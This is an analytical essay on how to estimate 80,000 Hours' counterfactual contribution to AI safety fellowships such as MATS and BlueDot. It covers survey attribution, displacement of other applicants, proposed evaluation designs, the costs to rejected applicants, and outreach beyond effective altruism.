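BlueDot asked where people had heard of a course, Coefficient Giving asked what had influenced their careers, and 80,000 Hours counts positions that people got after finding them on its job board. One person can easily appear in all three sets of figures, so adding them up could count the same person three times. Suppose a physics student reads an 80,000 Hours article, follows a link to BlueDot, and says on BlueDot's form that she heard of the course from 80,000 Hours. A year later she sees MATS on the job board, applies and gets in, and 80,000 Hours records a placement. When Coefficient Giving surveys her, she lists 80,000 Hours among her top four influences.

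All of these sources could also miss someone whom 80,000 Hours influenced indirectly. A man who has listened to the podcast for two years might join a reading group because of it, then apply to MATS when a friend in the group suggests it. He might never use the job board, and he would tell MATS that he heard of it from the friend. If a survey asked for his main influences, he might list the friend, the reading group, his mentor and a book, but not the podcast.

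The figures also can't be combined arithmetically. Jones gave each participant one source, so his percentages should add up to 100. Coefficient Giving let people name four influences, so its percentages could add up to as much as 400. 80,000 Hours counts positions, so someone who finds a fellowship on the board one year and a job the next could appear twice. The 15% is a share of the people on one course, the 20% is a share of a sample chosen by a funder, and the 142 is a raw count.

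The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. In the 2024 EA Survey, which covers people involved in effective altruism generally, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved, and 34% named it among the biggest influences on their ability to do good. 80,000 Hours reports both figures. The two don't conflict, because an organisation can more easily be one of several things that drew somebody in than one of the biggest influences on what they later achieve.

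Survey results also depend on who replies. Of the 17 training programmes examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims about what participants went on to do. A percentage means much less if most people asked didn't answer, since those with good outcomes are probably more likely to reply.

A fellowship could get a much better answer by asking on its application form what first got the applicant interested in AI safety and, separately, what prompted them to apply. For someone like Brewer, the two answers would be different. If the fellowship then published the answers for all applicants and for those who got in, as BlueDot partly did in 2024, readers could see how many people 80,000 Hours sends directly and how many it reaches long before they apply.

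## Whether these people would have found the fellowships anyway

Suppose a chemistry graduate finds MATS on an 80,000 Hours reading list, applies and gets in. Whether 80,000 Hours has added a researcher to the field depends on whether she would have applied without it, and whether her place would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good. 80,000 Hours has spent years on the first question, but the second probably matters more for a fellowship as selective as MATS.

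### How 80,000 Hours estimates its effect

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counts 107 "significant plan changes" by December 2013, most of them from a survey. To qualify, someone's plans had to shift by 20% in a way "plausibly attributable" to 80,000 Hours. By 2018, the organisation was also rating each change by how much difference it thought it had made, but it still started with people who said they had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours.

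In 2019, 80,000 Hours switched to two other measures. One relied on in-depth case studies. A staff member who used to be responsible for impact evaluation called it the closest they had come to a single measure of success, then listed its problems. It lagged years behind events and took hundreds of hours to compile. Staff disagreed about how to rate the same case, and one person might rate it differently at different times. In most cases 80,000 Hours staff had questioned people directly, which makes it awkward to say the advice made no difference. The organisation also couldn't publish the case studies, so outsiders couldn't check them.

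The other, simpler measure comes from 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, which counted people who had taken a new job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of 2,138 respondents, 266 qualified, though some of them may have done so anyway. If all of them had put the chance at exactly 30%, the expected number who wouldn't have is about 80 (266 × 0.3). Staff who read the answers thought 19 cases were the most impressive and another 69 were moderately impressive. These cases cover every problem 80,000 Hours advised on, and a 12-week fellowship isn't obviously either a job or a graduate course, so we can't tell from the survey how many of these people were fellows.

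People can't easily know what they would have done if they had never read a particular website. Koehler acknowledged that 80,000 Hours struggles to measure this and response rates accurately, and said the organization didn't put much weight on the case-study estimates. It tracks reading time and job board clicks partly because they are much easier to measure.

Headhunting allows a stricter test, because 80,000 Hours can check what the employer was doing as well as what the candidate remembers. Its 491 searches led to 24 placements, including 15 in 2025 for roles that 80,000 Hours says "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". It concedes that it is hard to be sure what would have happened otherwise. If an employer hadn't been considering someone, that is good evidence that the person wouldn't have got the job, but much weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty.

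80,000 Hours can't easily use this test for fellowships, because fellowships select from people who apply. MATS would not have been "considering" the chemistry graduate before she applied.

### Never, or a few months later

Many of these people would probably have applied anyway. MATS sends prospective applicants to 80,000 Hours' career guide, podcast, job board and advising calls, so some people who use those services already know about MATS. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026, thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The same is probably true of people who read a career review of several thousand words to the end.

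MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. Of those fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. People could give more than one answer, so between about a quarter and just over a third expected to be doing alignment research anyway. They probably didn't need much help to discover MATS, though 80,000 Hours may have interested some of them in alignment years earlier.

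Someone who would have applied eventually can still gain by applying sooner. Brewer guessed that friends at Oxford had brought forward a serious interest in AI safety by about six months. If 80,000 Hours does the same for someone who would otherwise start work in 2027, and transformative AI arrives in 2031, it has added an eighth to the time they have to contribute. If AI arrives in 2040 instead, the gain is about 4%. An earlier start is therefore worth most to people who, like 80,000 Hours, expect AI to advance quickly. But counting placements would overstate the benefit, because it would credit 80,000 Hours with a whole career rather than a fraction of one.

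### Who loses the place

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7% if we count only people who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following figures:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
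| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list, so MATS had one person in reserve for every two offers. A mentor had already said each of these people was worth taking. If the chemistry graduate had never applied, MATS would very likely have filled her place.

Evidence from MATS gives little reason to think that the last person admitted is much better than the first person left out, who would otherwise have had the place. In its review of winter 2023–24, MATS described the rejected applicants closest to the bar as "generally quite talented". The information in people's applications was also a poor guide to how they would do. According to MATS, it explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a commercial coding test helped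 predict who got in but had almost no relationship with those ratings. MATS can only make this comparison for people it admitted, so the test may still be useful for ruling out applicants who can't program.

MATS also believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people. If 80,000 Hours finds one of them, losing a merely good applicant hardly matters. Thomas-Walters replies that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without a fellowship. Both points seem right to me, and together they suggest that 80,000 Hours adds the most when it finds someone exceptional who has had no contact with the field, such as a physicist who has never met anyone working on alignment.

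Mentors' rankings may also leave out how much applicants care about existential risk. Kidd says a growing number of mentors mainly want people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, which he thinks is good. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, was "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk. If the critic is right and 80,000 Hours' readers care more than the people they displace, the rankings could understate the value of their places.

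### A worked example

We can put the two questions into one rough formula:

net effect per person = chance they would not otherwise have applied × chance of admission × (value of training them − value of training the person they displace)

The example below uses only invented numbers to compare 1,000 people whom 80,000 Hours sends to a selective fellowship with 1,000 whom it sends to a course that can add places.

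| | Selective fellowship | Course that adds places |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they would not otherwise have applied | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of admission | 5% | 60% |
| Value of training them | 10 | 1 |
| Value of training the person displaced | 9 | 0 |
| Net effect per 1,000 people | 20 | 240 |

The fellowship admits 50 of the 1,000, and each is worth 10 units. Of those 50, 30 would have applied anyway, and the other 20 each took a place from someone worth 9 units. The net gain from 80,000 Hours is therefore 20 units, the same as training two extra fellows, rather than the full 500.

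This result is very sensitive to the gap between the two people. If the displaced applicants were worth 8 instead of 9, the gain would double. If one of the 20 additional fellows were worth 200, the gain would rise from 20 to 210, with almost all of it coming from that fellow.

The course is an estimated twelve times better, even though each place is worth only a tenth as much, because 240 extra people take it without displacing anyone. This estimate is too high if the course has to pay more discussion leaders or if people learn less in larger groups. But some programmes do work this way. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, says a programme might accept everyone above a fixed standard, so it could take 25 people instead of 15 if 25 met it.

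The size of MATS isn't completely fixed either. In winter 2023–24 it had too little money to admit everyone its mentors wanted, and cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more fellows. Mentors now seem to be the main limit, and Kidd considers them much rarer than strong fellows. 80,000 Hours might therefore do more for MATS by persuading one experienced researcher to mentor than by sending it a hundred more good applicants.

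The formula also leaves out what displaced people do next. Someone who narrowly misses MATS may take someone else's place at ERA, and that person may then try SPAR. The person who ends up without training could be much weaker than the one on MATS's waiting list. In that case, the gap is wider than one unit and the table understates the gain.

The same problem recurs when fellows look for jobs. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement only makes the field bigger if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, in a field mostly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* similarly argues that training programmes mostly select and produce researchers, while advocacy and running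 organisations are more neglected.

What fellows get out of the training also matters. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills benefit the field, but a stronger CV may only help a former fellow get a job that another applicant would have done equally well. It can also help an employer choose whom to hire.

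### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ERA and SPAR, and none had published a comparison group. None had followed up rejected applicants or chosen participants at random. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began, and only one had published its full cost per successful outcome.

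She was careful not to blame them. Most of these programmes last less than six months, and the people who run them have little spare time and no training in evaluation. But almost all have more applicants than places, score those applicants and keep their contact details, so they could follow up with the people they narrowly rejected. 80,000 Hours wasn't one of the 17, but she singled out its headhunting test as the only attempt she had found to consider whether an employer would have hired someone else.

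Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, said its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they got hired. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and he presumed that any of them with a better option, such as an immediate job, would have taken it. He also pointed to the 2024 alumni survey, in which 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is vague, and MATS hasn't reported the two answers separately. More usefully, MATS found that 10% of alumni thought the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

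Another commenter suggested that MATS choose one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with anyone else. He added that the program's most important results, such as new organisations and senior hires, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear. He also thinks there may be only a few years until AGI, so even one cohort of slightly worse fellows could be a significant loss.

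These are serious objections to a randomised trial, but Thomas-Walters had proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people who scored just above the admission cutoff with people who scored just below it. Because the two groups were almost equally good when they applied, a large difference between them later is probably due to the programme. MATS could do this with past cohorts, so no mentor would have to accept a different fellow and nobody would have to wait for results. She suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which LinkedIn profiles often show. She also pointed out that it would be easy to compare how long each group took to find a first job in the field.

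The method measures the effect only on people near the cutoff, so it might miss a much larger effect on the best fellows. Many people who narrowly miss MATS will do another fellowship, which makes MATS look less useful than it would if they had done none. MATS also has no single cutoff, because each mentor or team ranks its own applicants.

Small samples are also a problem. Suppose MATS compared everyone it made an offer to in summer 2026 with everyone on the waiting list, and about half of all these people ended up working in AI safety. By my calculation, the share working in AI safety would have to differ by about 22 percentage points between the groups for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thomas-Walters wants programmes to combine their data to get larger samples.

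Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has never published them. They may be excellent, but applicants can't use them to choose between programmes, and other programmes can't learn from them. ML4Good responded to the review more openly, by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

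### People who narrowly miss an advising call

80,000 Hours could use the same design for its advising calls, and in some ways it would work better there than at MATS. Most applicants don't get a call, and staff have assessed thousands of applications by hand. If they recorded how close each decision was, 80,000 Hours could compare the people it only just accepted with those it only just refused. A year later it could find out how many in each group had applied to a fellowship, how many had got in and how many were working in AI safety.

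80,000 Hours could study far more people. With 500 in each group, the test could detect a difference of about nine percentage points, even in the worst case, where half of them reach the outcome. People also apply for fellowships within months, so 80,000 Hours wouldn't need to wait for anyone to found an organisation.

80,000 Hours could even run a small lottery. When staff can't decide between two applicants and have time for only one call, tossing a coin is about as fair as any other way of choosing. Kidd's objection about volunteer mentors wouldn't apply, because advisers are paid staff and a call takes much less of their time than three months of supervision.

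Such a study would measure only the effect of the call. People who are refused one can still read the lists, use the job board and talk to the AI adviser, and if those are good enough, the call may add little. In the 2022 user survey, people who had changed jobs or courses most often named the website as the most important influence, and 80,000 Hours can't withhold its website from selected people. The study also wouldn't show who lost a place when someone who had a call got into MATS. But it would replace a guess about the first number in the formula with a measurement, at least for one service.

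### What rejected applicants pay

If 80,000 Hours persuades more people to apply for the same number of places, more people will be rejected. The applicant who wrote *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* spent 31 hours on the process in 2024, including nine interviews in a single week. That applicant was unusually successful, with offers from five mentors, and most people spend much less time. In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 people wouldn't otherwise have applied to the fellowship, and 380 of them are rejected. If those 380 people spend five hours each, that adds up to 1,900 hours, close to a full working year, for a net gain equal to two fellows.

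That could still be worthwhile for the field, but the burden falls on people who don't benefit. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account by Ávila, describes 18 rejections, mostly in the first round, from programmes including GovAI, ERA and Horizon. Many programmes didn't expect to finish selection until May, which made it hard to plan for the summer or find housing. By June 2024 Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

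In the 2022 user survey, 26 people (about 1% of respondents) said 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, citing reasons that included demoralisation and taking jobs that suited them badly. But people who gave up on the field after repeated rejections are unlikely to fill in a survey from 80,000 Hours, and Koehler accepted that these figures can't be taken at face value.

Some of the burden on applicants is avoidable. Ávila suggests that programmes keep the first stage short, publish figures on whom they have accepted before, and offer a sentence of feedback to people who reach the later stages. MATS now publishes a lot about its applicants. It has also defended its demanding selection process, arguing that mentors' time is scarce, and said that applicants often found the problems fun and useful practice. It based this claim on conversations with past applicants and fellows, who may have enjoyed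 the tasks more than the average rejected applicant.

A commenter on Thomas-Walters's review argued that fellowships also save employers time by identifying good candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service. Extra applicants add to that service only if some of them are better than the people already applying. Employers already get more weak applications from the job board than they used to, and each one takes time to read.

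Early encouragement can also help people who are rejected the first time. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors in 2026 ranked 26% of the returning applicants who reached the final stage of the experimental machine learning track, compared with 15% of first-timers. Part of this difference is self-selection, because people who came close are more likely to try again. But others may have spent the time learning to do research, and someone who first hears about MATS a year earlier has an extra year to do that. For most applicants, the useful advice is to apply to MATS and also plan a less selective course or a small research project for the months after a rejection.

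## How far 80,000 Hours reaches beyond effective altruism

If 80,000 Hours is most useful when it finds strong applicants with no contacts in AI safety, it should look outside effective altruism, because committed effective altruists often have a friend who can tell them about MATS. Supporters believe that 80,000 Hours brings many outsiders directly into AI safety. Sceptics suspect that it turns people into effective altruists first, or mostly attracts people who already think like them. Both could be partly right, because the millions who see its work may be quite different from the few who act on it.

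### An audience much larger than the movement

80,000 Hours had 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, about twice as many as two years earlier. The website's 6.6 million visits that year are a less reliable measure of audience size, because one regular reader could account for dozens of them. Penguin Random House's *80,000 Hours* page, which advertises the organisation's new book, gives a figure of four million readers a year.

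Effective altruism is much smaller by comparison. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in its *EA Survey 2019* that about 6,500 people were active in the movement, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000. It first estimated what share of the movement had answered the survey. To do this, it compared the number of respondents who said they used the Effective Altruism Forum with the forum's rough total number of users, and did the same for local groups. Both comparisons gave a response rate of about 40%. The survey had 926 highly engaged respondents, which implies about 2,315 such people in total (926 ÷ 0.4).

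Moderately engaged people are harder to count because they are less likely to see the survey. If it reached 30% of them, the whole movement had about 4,800 people, and if it reached only 10%, about 9,600.

Effective altruism has grown since 2019, but even under a much looser definition of involvement, it has far fewer people than the 80,000 Hours newsletter has subscribers. In 2025 about 58,000 people took some active step to explore effective altruism through the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes, and clicking one link in the Centre's newsletter was enough to count. Even if all of them also subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter, they would make up only about a tenth of its subscribers. The 58,000 leaves out people who engage only through other organisations, but there would have to be hundreds of thousands of them to close the gap.

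### Ten million views

The gap is even wider for video. The first long film on AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, has more than ten million views. If 10,000 effective altruists had each watched it ten times, they would account for about 1% of those views. The 34-minute film retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Its makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but it got nearly two million in its first week.

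The channel's second film is about the day Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours reports that the film has had more than three million views and a recommendation from Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube. So the first film's success wasn't a complete fluke, although it remains far more popular than the second.

Many of the first people to watch the *AI 2027* film came from the 80,000 Hours newsletter. YouTube then showed it to others, who were more likely to click on it than the early audience. This is fairly good evidence that the film interested people who didn't already follow 80,000 Hours. But the average view lasted only about ten minutes, and the video team doesn't know how much that is worth. It thinks viewers are less likely than website readers to be the people 80,000 Hours is looking for, but more likely to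 be people who would never have found it otherwise. Its estimates of the value of an hour of viewing range from 1/300 to 1/3 of the value of an hour spent reading the website.

By the end of 2025, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the film. At the top of that range, a third, those hours are worth about three times all the reading people did on the 80,000 Hours website in 2024, but at the bottom, one three-hundredth, they are worth only about 3% of it. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether viewers did anything differently afterwards, and it hadn't decided what it wanted them to do next. Someone can watch the whole film and never hear that fellowships exist.

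### A career book for the general public

Benjamin Todd's 2026 book *80,000 Hours* may be better at reaching people who aren't looking for AI safety. Its publishers promise a guide to a "fulfilling, AI-proof career", which should appeal to anyone who dislikes their job or fears losing it. Publishers Weekly's review highlights its advice to "get good at something that helps others" instead of following a passion. Two new chapters cover AI, one on its effects on the job market and the other on why Todd considers it the most pressing issue facing society. The book thus preserves some of the indirect route that critics of the 2025 shift feared losing.

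Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page calls the book an instant Sunday Times bestseller, and the American bookshop Tattered Cover's *80,000 Hours* (2026) listing calls it a national bestseller. Bestseller lists rank books by their sales in a particular week, so neither label shows how many people have bought it. Penguin hoped to reach about 200,000 readers within two years, compared with roughly 60,000 for Todd's earlier, self-published version. 80,000 Hours was already giving away around 41,000 books a year between 2022 and 2024, so the target is ambitious but not on a completely different scale.

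Who buys the book matters as much as how many people buy it. The bookshop Tattered Cover quotes The Economist, which called it "original and helpful", and Cal Newport, who writes popular books about work. Most of their readers are unfamiliar with effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *We’ve Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* thanks Cate Hall, Andy Masley and Bentham's Bulldog, writers whom many effective altruists already follow. Someone who finds the book in a shop is more likely to be new to these ideas than someone who buys it because a blogger they follow praised it, but both would count equally in sales figures.

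### Being seen and being recruited

80,000 Hours has paid to reach people unfamiliar with it, with mixed results. It spent $4.8 million on adverts and sponsorships, which helped its marketing reach hundreds of millions of people. Its newsletter gained about 283,000 subscribers between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Even if the marketing reached only 100 million people and brought in all those subscribers, fewer than three in every thousand people reached signed up.

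At first, the results of advertising met or exceeded the organisation's expectations on average. 80,000 Hours later decided that the adverts were bringing in too few promising people for the money, and planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. In the second half of 2025, its newsletter grew more slowly and visits to its website fell, which it attributes mainly to the cuts.

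This supports the sceptics, but it doesn't show that outsiders are unsuitable for AI safety. An advert is a weak introduction to a difficult subject, and someone who clicks on one may need years to act. 80,000 Hours also decides for itself who counts as "promising". If its staff look for people who resemble those who have done well before, and many of those were effective altruists, they could underrate capable outsiders.

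80,000 Hours is still trying to reach new people. Its marketing team has experimented with attracting "AI-first" audiences, who are interested in AI before hearing any argument about doing good. It also planned to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries.

People who run effective altruist organisations value recruiting someone far more than making someone aware of the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders who work on building the movement. The median answer implied that one new, highly engaged effective altruist was worth 10,000 people who had heard about the movement in some depth, for example from a long article. Several respondents found the question very hard, and the answers varied enormously. Still, anyone who accepts a ratio like that should care much less about getting ten million views than about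 who the few hundred most committed viewers are.

### What a survey of effective altruists can show

80,000 Hours does recruit people into effective altruism. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important for getting them involved, and 15.8% said they had first heard of effective altruism there. That second figure was between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015. Among the people who had joined most recently, it was about a quarter.

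80,000 Hours promoted the survey to its own audience, which pushed these numbers up. Without the respondents it referred, the share who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called the organisation important falls from 59% to 53%. It is still one of the main ways into the movement by either count. Koehler says that growing the movement has never been a target in her time at 80,000 Hours, and that it happens because staff think getting involved often helps people have a useful career.

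However, the survey can't show what share of 80,000 Hours' users become effective altruists, because it only covers people who are already involved. Someone who read a career review, took a BlueDot course and got a job in AI policy without any interest in effective altruism would probably never see the survey.

To turn the question round, we also need the size of both groups:

share of users who become effective altruists ≈ (share of effective altruists who credit 80,000 Hours × number of effective altruists) ÷ number of users

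If there are 6,500 effective altruists and 59% of them credit 80,000 Hours, that is about 3,800 people, equivalent to 0.7% of the newsletter's 562,535 subscribers. With 10,000 effective altruists, it would be about 1%. The estimate is crude because the size of the movement comes from 2019, subscribers are only a stand-in for users, and people who call 80,000 Hours important may have joined the movement for other reasons. But the 1% figure would have to be about fifty times too low for half of the subscribers to be effective altruists.

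The sceptics could still be right about fellowships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 of 500,000 subscribers are effective altruists and that one in ten of them applies to a fellowship. If one in a thousand of the other subscribers applies, effective altruists will make up about half of the applicants (500 of 995), despite being 1% of the audience.

The EA Survey also suggests that 80,000 Hours brings in people the movement's other channels tend to miss. Among non-white respondents, 22.4% first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13.4% of white respondents. The same was true of 19.5% of women and 14.3% of men. So even when 80,000 Hours turns newcomers into effective altruists, it may be changing the movement's demographics.

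### What 80,000 Hours' own users said

In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked people how engaged they were with effective altruism. The answers are easy to misread because of how the options described each level.

| Engagement | Share of respondents | Examples given for this level |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | Helping to lead a group, or working at an effective altruist organisation |
| Considerable | 23% | Attending a major conference, or applying for career coaching |
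| Moderate | 34% | Subscribing to the 80,000 Hours podcast |
| Mild | 24% | Spending about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website |
| None | 4% | Has heard of effective altruism but doesn't engage with it |

In the survey, 38% of users were in the top two levels of engagement with effective altruism, meaning they said they often or heavily used its principles in their decisions. This figure is more informative than the 96% who counted as engaged at any level, which can include people whose only contact with the movement was through 80,000 Hours. Anyone who had used 80,000 Hours for more than a few hours could count as mildly engaged, and a podcast subscriber could count as moderately engaged. The survey also had no option for people who had never heard of effective altruism.

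The 38% probably overstates the share among ordinary readers. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey in its newsletter and podcast, but also on the Effective Altruism Forum and in Facebook groups for effective altruists. It emailed everyone it had advised, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had helped. People who already knew 80,000 Hours well were therefore the most likely to reply. They may be more relevant to fellowships than the average reader, since people who have had a call or changed their plans are more likely to apply.

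Even these more committed users didn't all share 80,000 Hours' priorities. When asked which problems were among the most pressing, 59% chose AI safety and policy, which 80,000 Hours ranks first, while 49% chose climate change and 47% chose poverty and health.

Some of the survey's other percentages are less useful than they look:

- The summary says that 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours. It lists this alongside the 5% who learned of the movement from a local group and the 4% who learned of it from LessWrong, which are answers to a different question. If the 61% had really learned of it from 80,000 Hours, the figure would mean almost the opposite.
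- It also says that 64% of respondents had found the Effective Altruism Forum influential, but only 59% had been influenced by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum. The 64% is probably a share of that 59%, which would make it about 38% of everyone.
- Of the people who said how they had found 80,000 Hours, 12% named a blog or website related to effective altruism and 8% a local group. Because of a software fault, very few people answered.

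80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising calls in 2024. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted about 3,900 people that year who were involved enough to do something like attend one of the movement's main conferences. If each of them had applied once, they would have sent about 41% of the applications. Some people apply more than once, but most applicants still probably came from outside the movement's committed core. Committed effective altruists could, however, have taken most of the 1,317 calls.

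### Whom 80,000 Hours is looking for

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says it considers itself "part of the EA ecosystem" but acts on its own views, and that its current audience is "much wider than the EA community". The strategy gives no figures for its audience, but the newsletter and video numbers leave little doubt that the claim is true.

The strategy targets English-speaking students and professionals, usually aged 18 to 45, who have unusually high ability and are unusually open to impartial, "scope-sensitive" thinking. Such thinking means giving strangers' interests proper weight and caring more about a problem when it affects more people. Both ideas are central to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours doesn't require people to hold them already or to join anything, but it expects those who are open to them to have more impact.

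80,000 Hours openly selects for a way of thinking, which is less restrictive than selecting for membership in effective altruism. Many doctors, civil servants and engineers who have never heard of effective altruism would agree that saving a hundred people is better than saving ten. But 80,000 Hours might treat two equally good machine learning researchers differently if one is moved by that kind of argument and the other just finds AI safety interesting.

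In a footnote, 80,000 Hours asks whether it should help people who want to work on its top problems but are "less altruistically motivated". It answers by comparing how much good it could do by helping each person with the next best use of its time. This limits advising much more than the website, because an adviser can only talk to one person at a time, while the website can serve readers outside its target audience with almost no extra work. If 80,000 Hours counts openness to its ideas in someone's favour when choosing whom to advise, callers will tend to be closer to effective altruism than readers are, even if the advisers never ask whether they belong to the movement.

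80,000 Hours also counts language models that serve its target audience as part of that audience. A student who asks a chatbot how to get into AI safety might receive advice that came from the 80,000 Hours website. She could then apply to MATS without visiting the site, and surveys of newsletter subscribers or effective altruists would not include her.

### Sharing the programmes' view of AI safety

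The programmes may favour people who have absorbed 80,000 Hours' way of thinking. Jones suspects that this helped applicants who came through 80,000 Hours get into BlueDot's course. Some of them may have thought that way already, but others may have learned it from 80,000 Hours' articles, which would mean that the articles helped people from outside effective altruism get in.

Other details in Jones's review suggest that knowing the right language helps. BlueDot made most of its decisions from three open questions on the application form. It gave only a "neutral" rating to a fifth of the people it later counted as strong participants. Looking back at their applications, Jones thought the main problem was a vague "path to impact", meaning an account of how their work would eventually do some good. 80,000 Hours' readers have had a lot of practice with that question. A good engineer who has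 never come across it might write a weak answer and then do well on the course. When Jones checked on a few people BlueDot had rejected, some appeared to be getting into AI safety anyway.

BlueDot responded by changing the form and publishing guidance for applicants to its governance course. These changes make it easier for outsiders to compete and should make applicants' reading habits matter less. If people from 80,000 Hours kept their advantage after such changes, it would be harder to dismiss that advantage as familiarity with the vocabulary.

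At the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, Rethink Priorities asked leaders of effective altruism how far they agreed with various statements about AI safety. They agreed most strongly that the field should include "many more people who are not into effective altruism", as global health and animal welfare do. They also generally agreed that most outreach about AI shouldn't present effective altruism's ideas or assume its frameworks, and that top universities should have separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism.

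Yet most also leaned towards making some of the movement's principles, such as scope sensitivity, a core part of AI safety, though many took no side. They seem to want newcomers to pick up some of effective altruism's habits without having to join it. This is close to what 80,000 Hours is attempting, perhaps unsurprisingly, since it helped to run the survey. Only 25 people took part. They had half an hour to answer, and the organisers had chosen them partly for their work on the movement's branding and funding. The results describe what a small group of leaders wanted and don't measure how many outsiders AI safety has attracted.

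Employers may not ask for much familiarity with effective altruism either. In a related survey of other organisations in the movement, most of the seven respondents thought that junior and senior recruits needed at most a basic knowledge of it. Seven responses are far too few to generalise from, but one might expect these organisations to require more knowledge than other employers.

### Data that would decide between the two views

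Fellowships could learn a lot by also asking everyone who has used 80,000 Hours whether they considered themselves effective altruists when they first came across it, and whether they do now.

| When they first found 80,000 Hours | When they applied to the fellowship | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Not an effective altruist | Not an effective altruist | Came into AI safety from outside the movement |
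| Not an effective altruist | An effective altruist | Joined the movement on the way |
| An effective altruist | An effective altruist | Was already inside it |

If most fellows fell in the first row, supporters would have a strong case. If most fell in the other two, the sceptics would be largely right about fellowships, even if many people watch the videos. The second row would still include people who were new to AI safety, so that result wouldn't mean 80,000 Hours had merely moved effective altruists around. With answers from 200 fellows, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is precise enough to tell a small minority from a majority. Several programmes could pool their answers to reach 200.

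A good question about engagement with effective altruism would ask what people believed and did, including whether they had attended a group or donated because of the movement's ideas. The label can mislead, because some people accept every principle of effective altruism but dislike the name. Using 80,000 Hours wouldn't count as engagement in itself.

Even then, the table wouldn't distinguish people whom 80,000 Hours persuaded from people who had always thought that way. To find out, 80,000 Hours would have to ask new newsletter subscribers about their values when they sign up and again a year later. If the answers of those who went on to apply for fellowships had barely changed, 80,000 Hours would seem mostly to find like-minded people. If their answers had moved towards effective altruism, persuasion would be more likely, though a friend or a student group could have persuaded them instead.

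80,000 Hours could also send half of its new subscribers an introduction to AI risk that relies on effective altruist ideas, and the other half one that simply describes the dangers and the jobs, then compare how many people in each half apply to BlueDot or a fellowship. If each version went to 50,000 people and 50 recipients of the first applied, the second would need a little over 80 applicants for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. 80,000 Hours has enough subscribers to try this, and it has said that it isn't sure how much to emphasise effective altruist thinking in future. It would also need to check who got in, because a plainer message might attract more applicants who then struggle to explain their path to impact.
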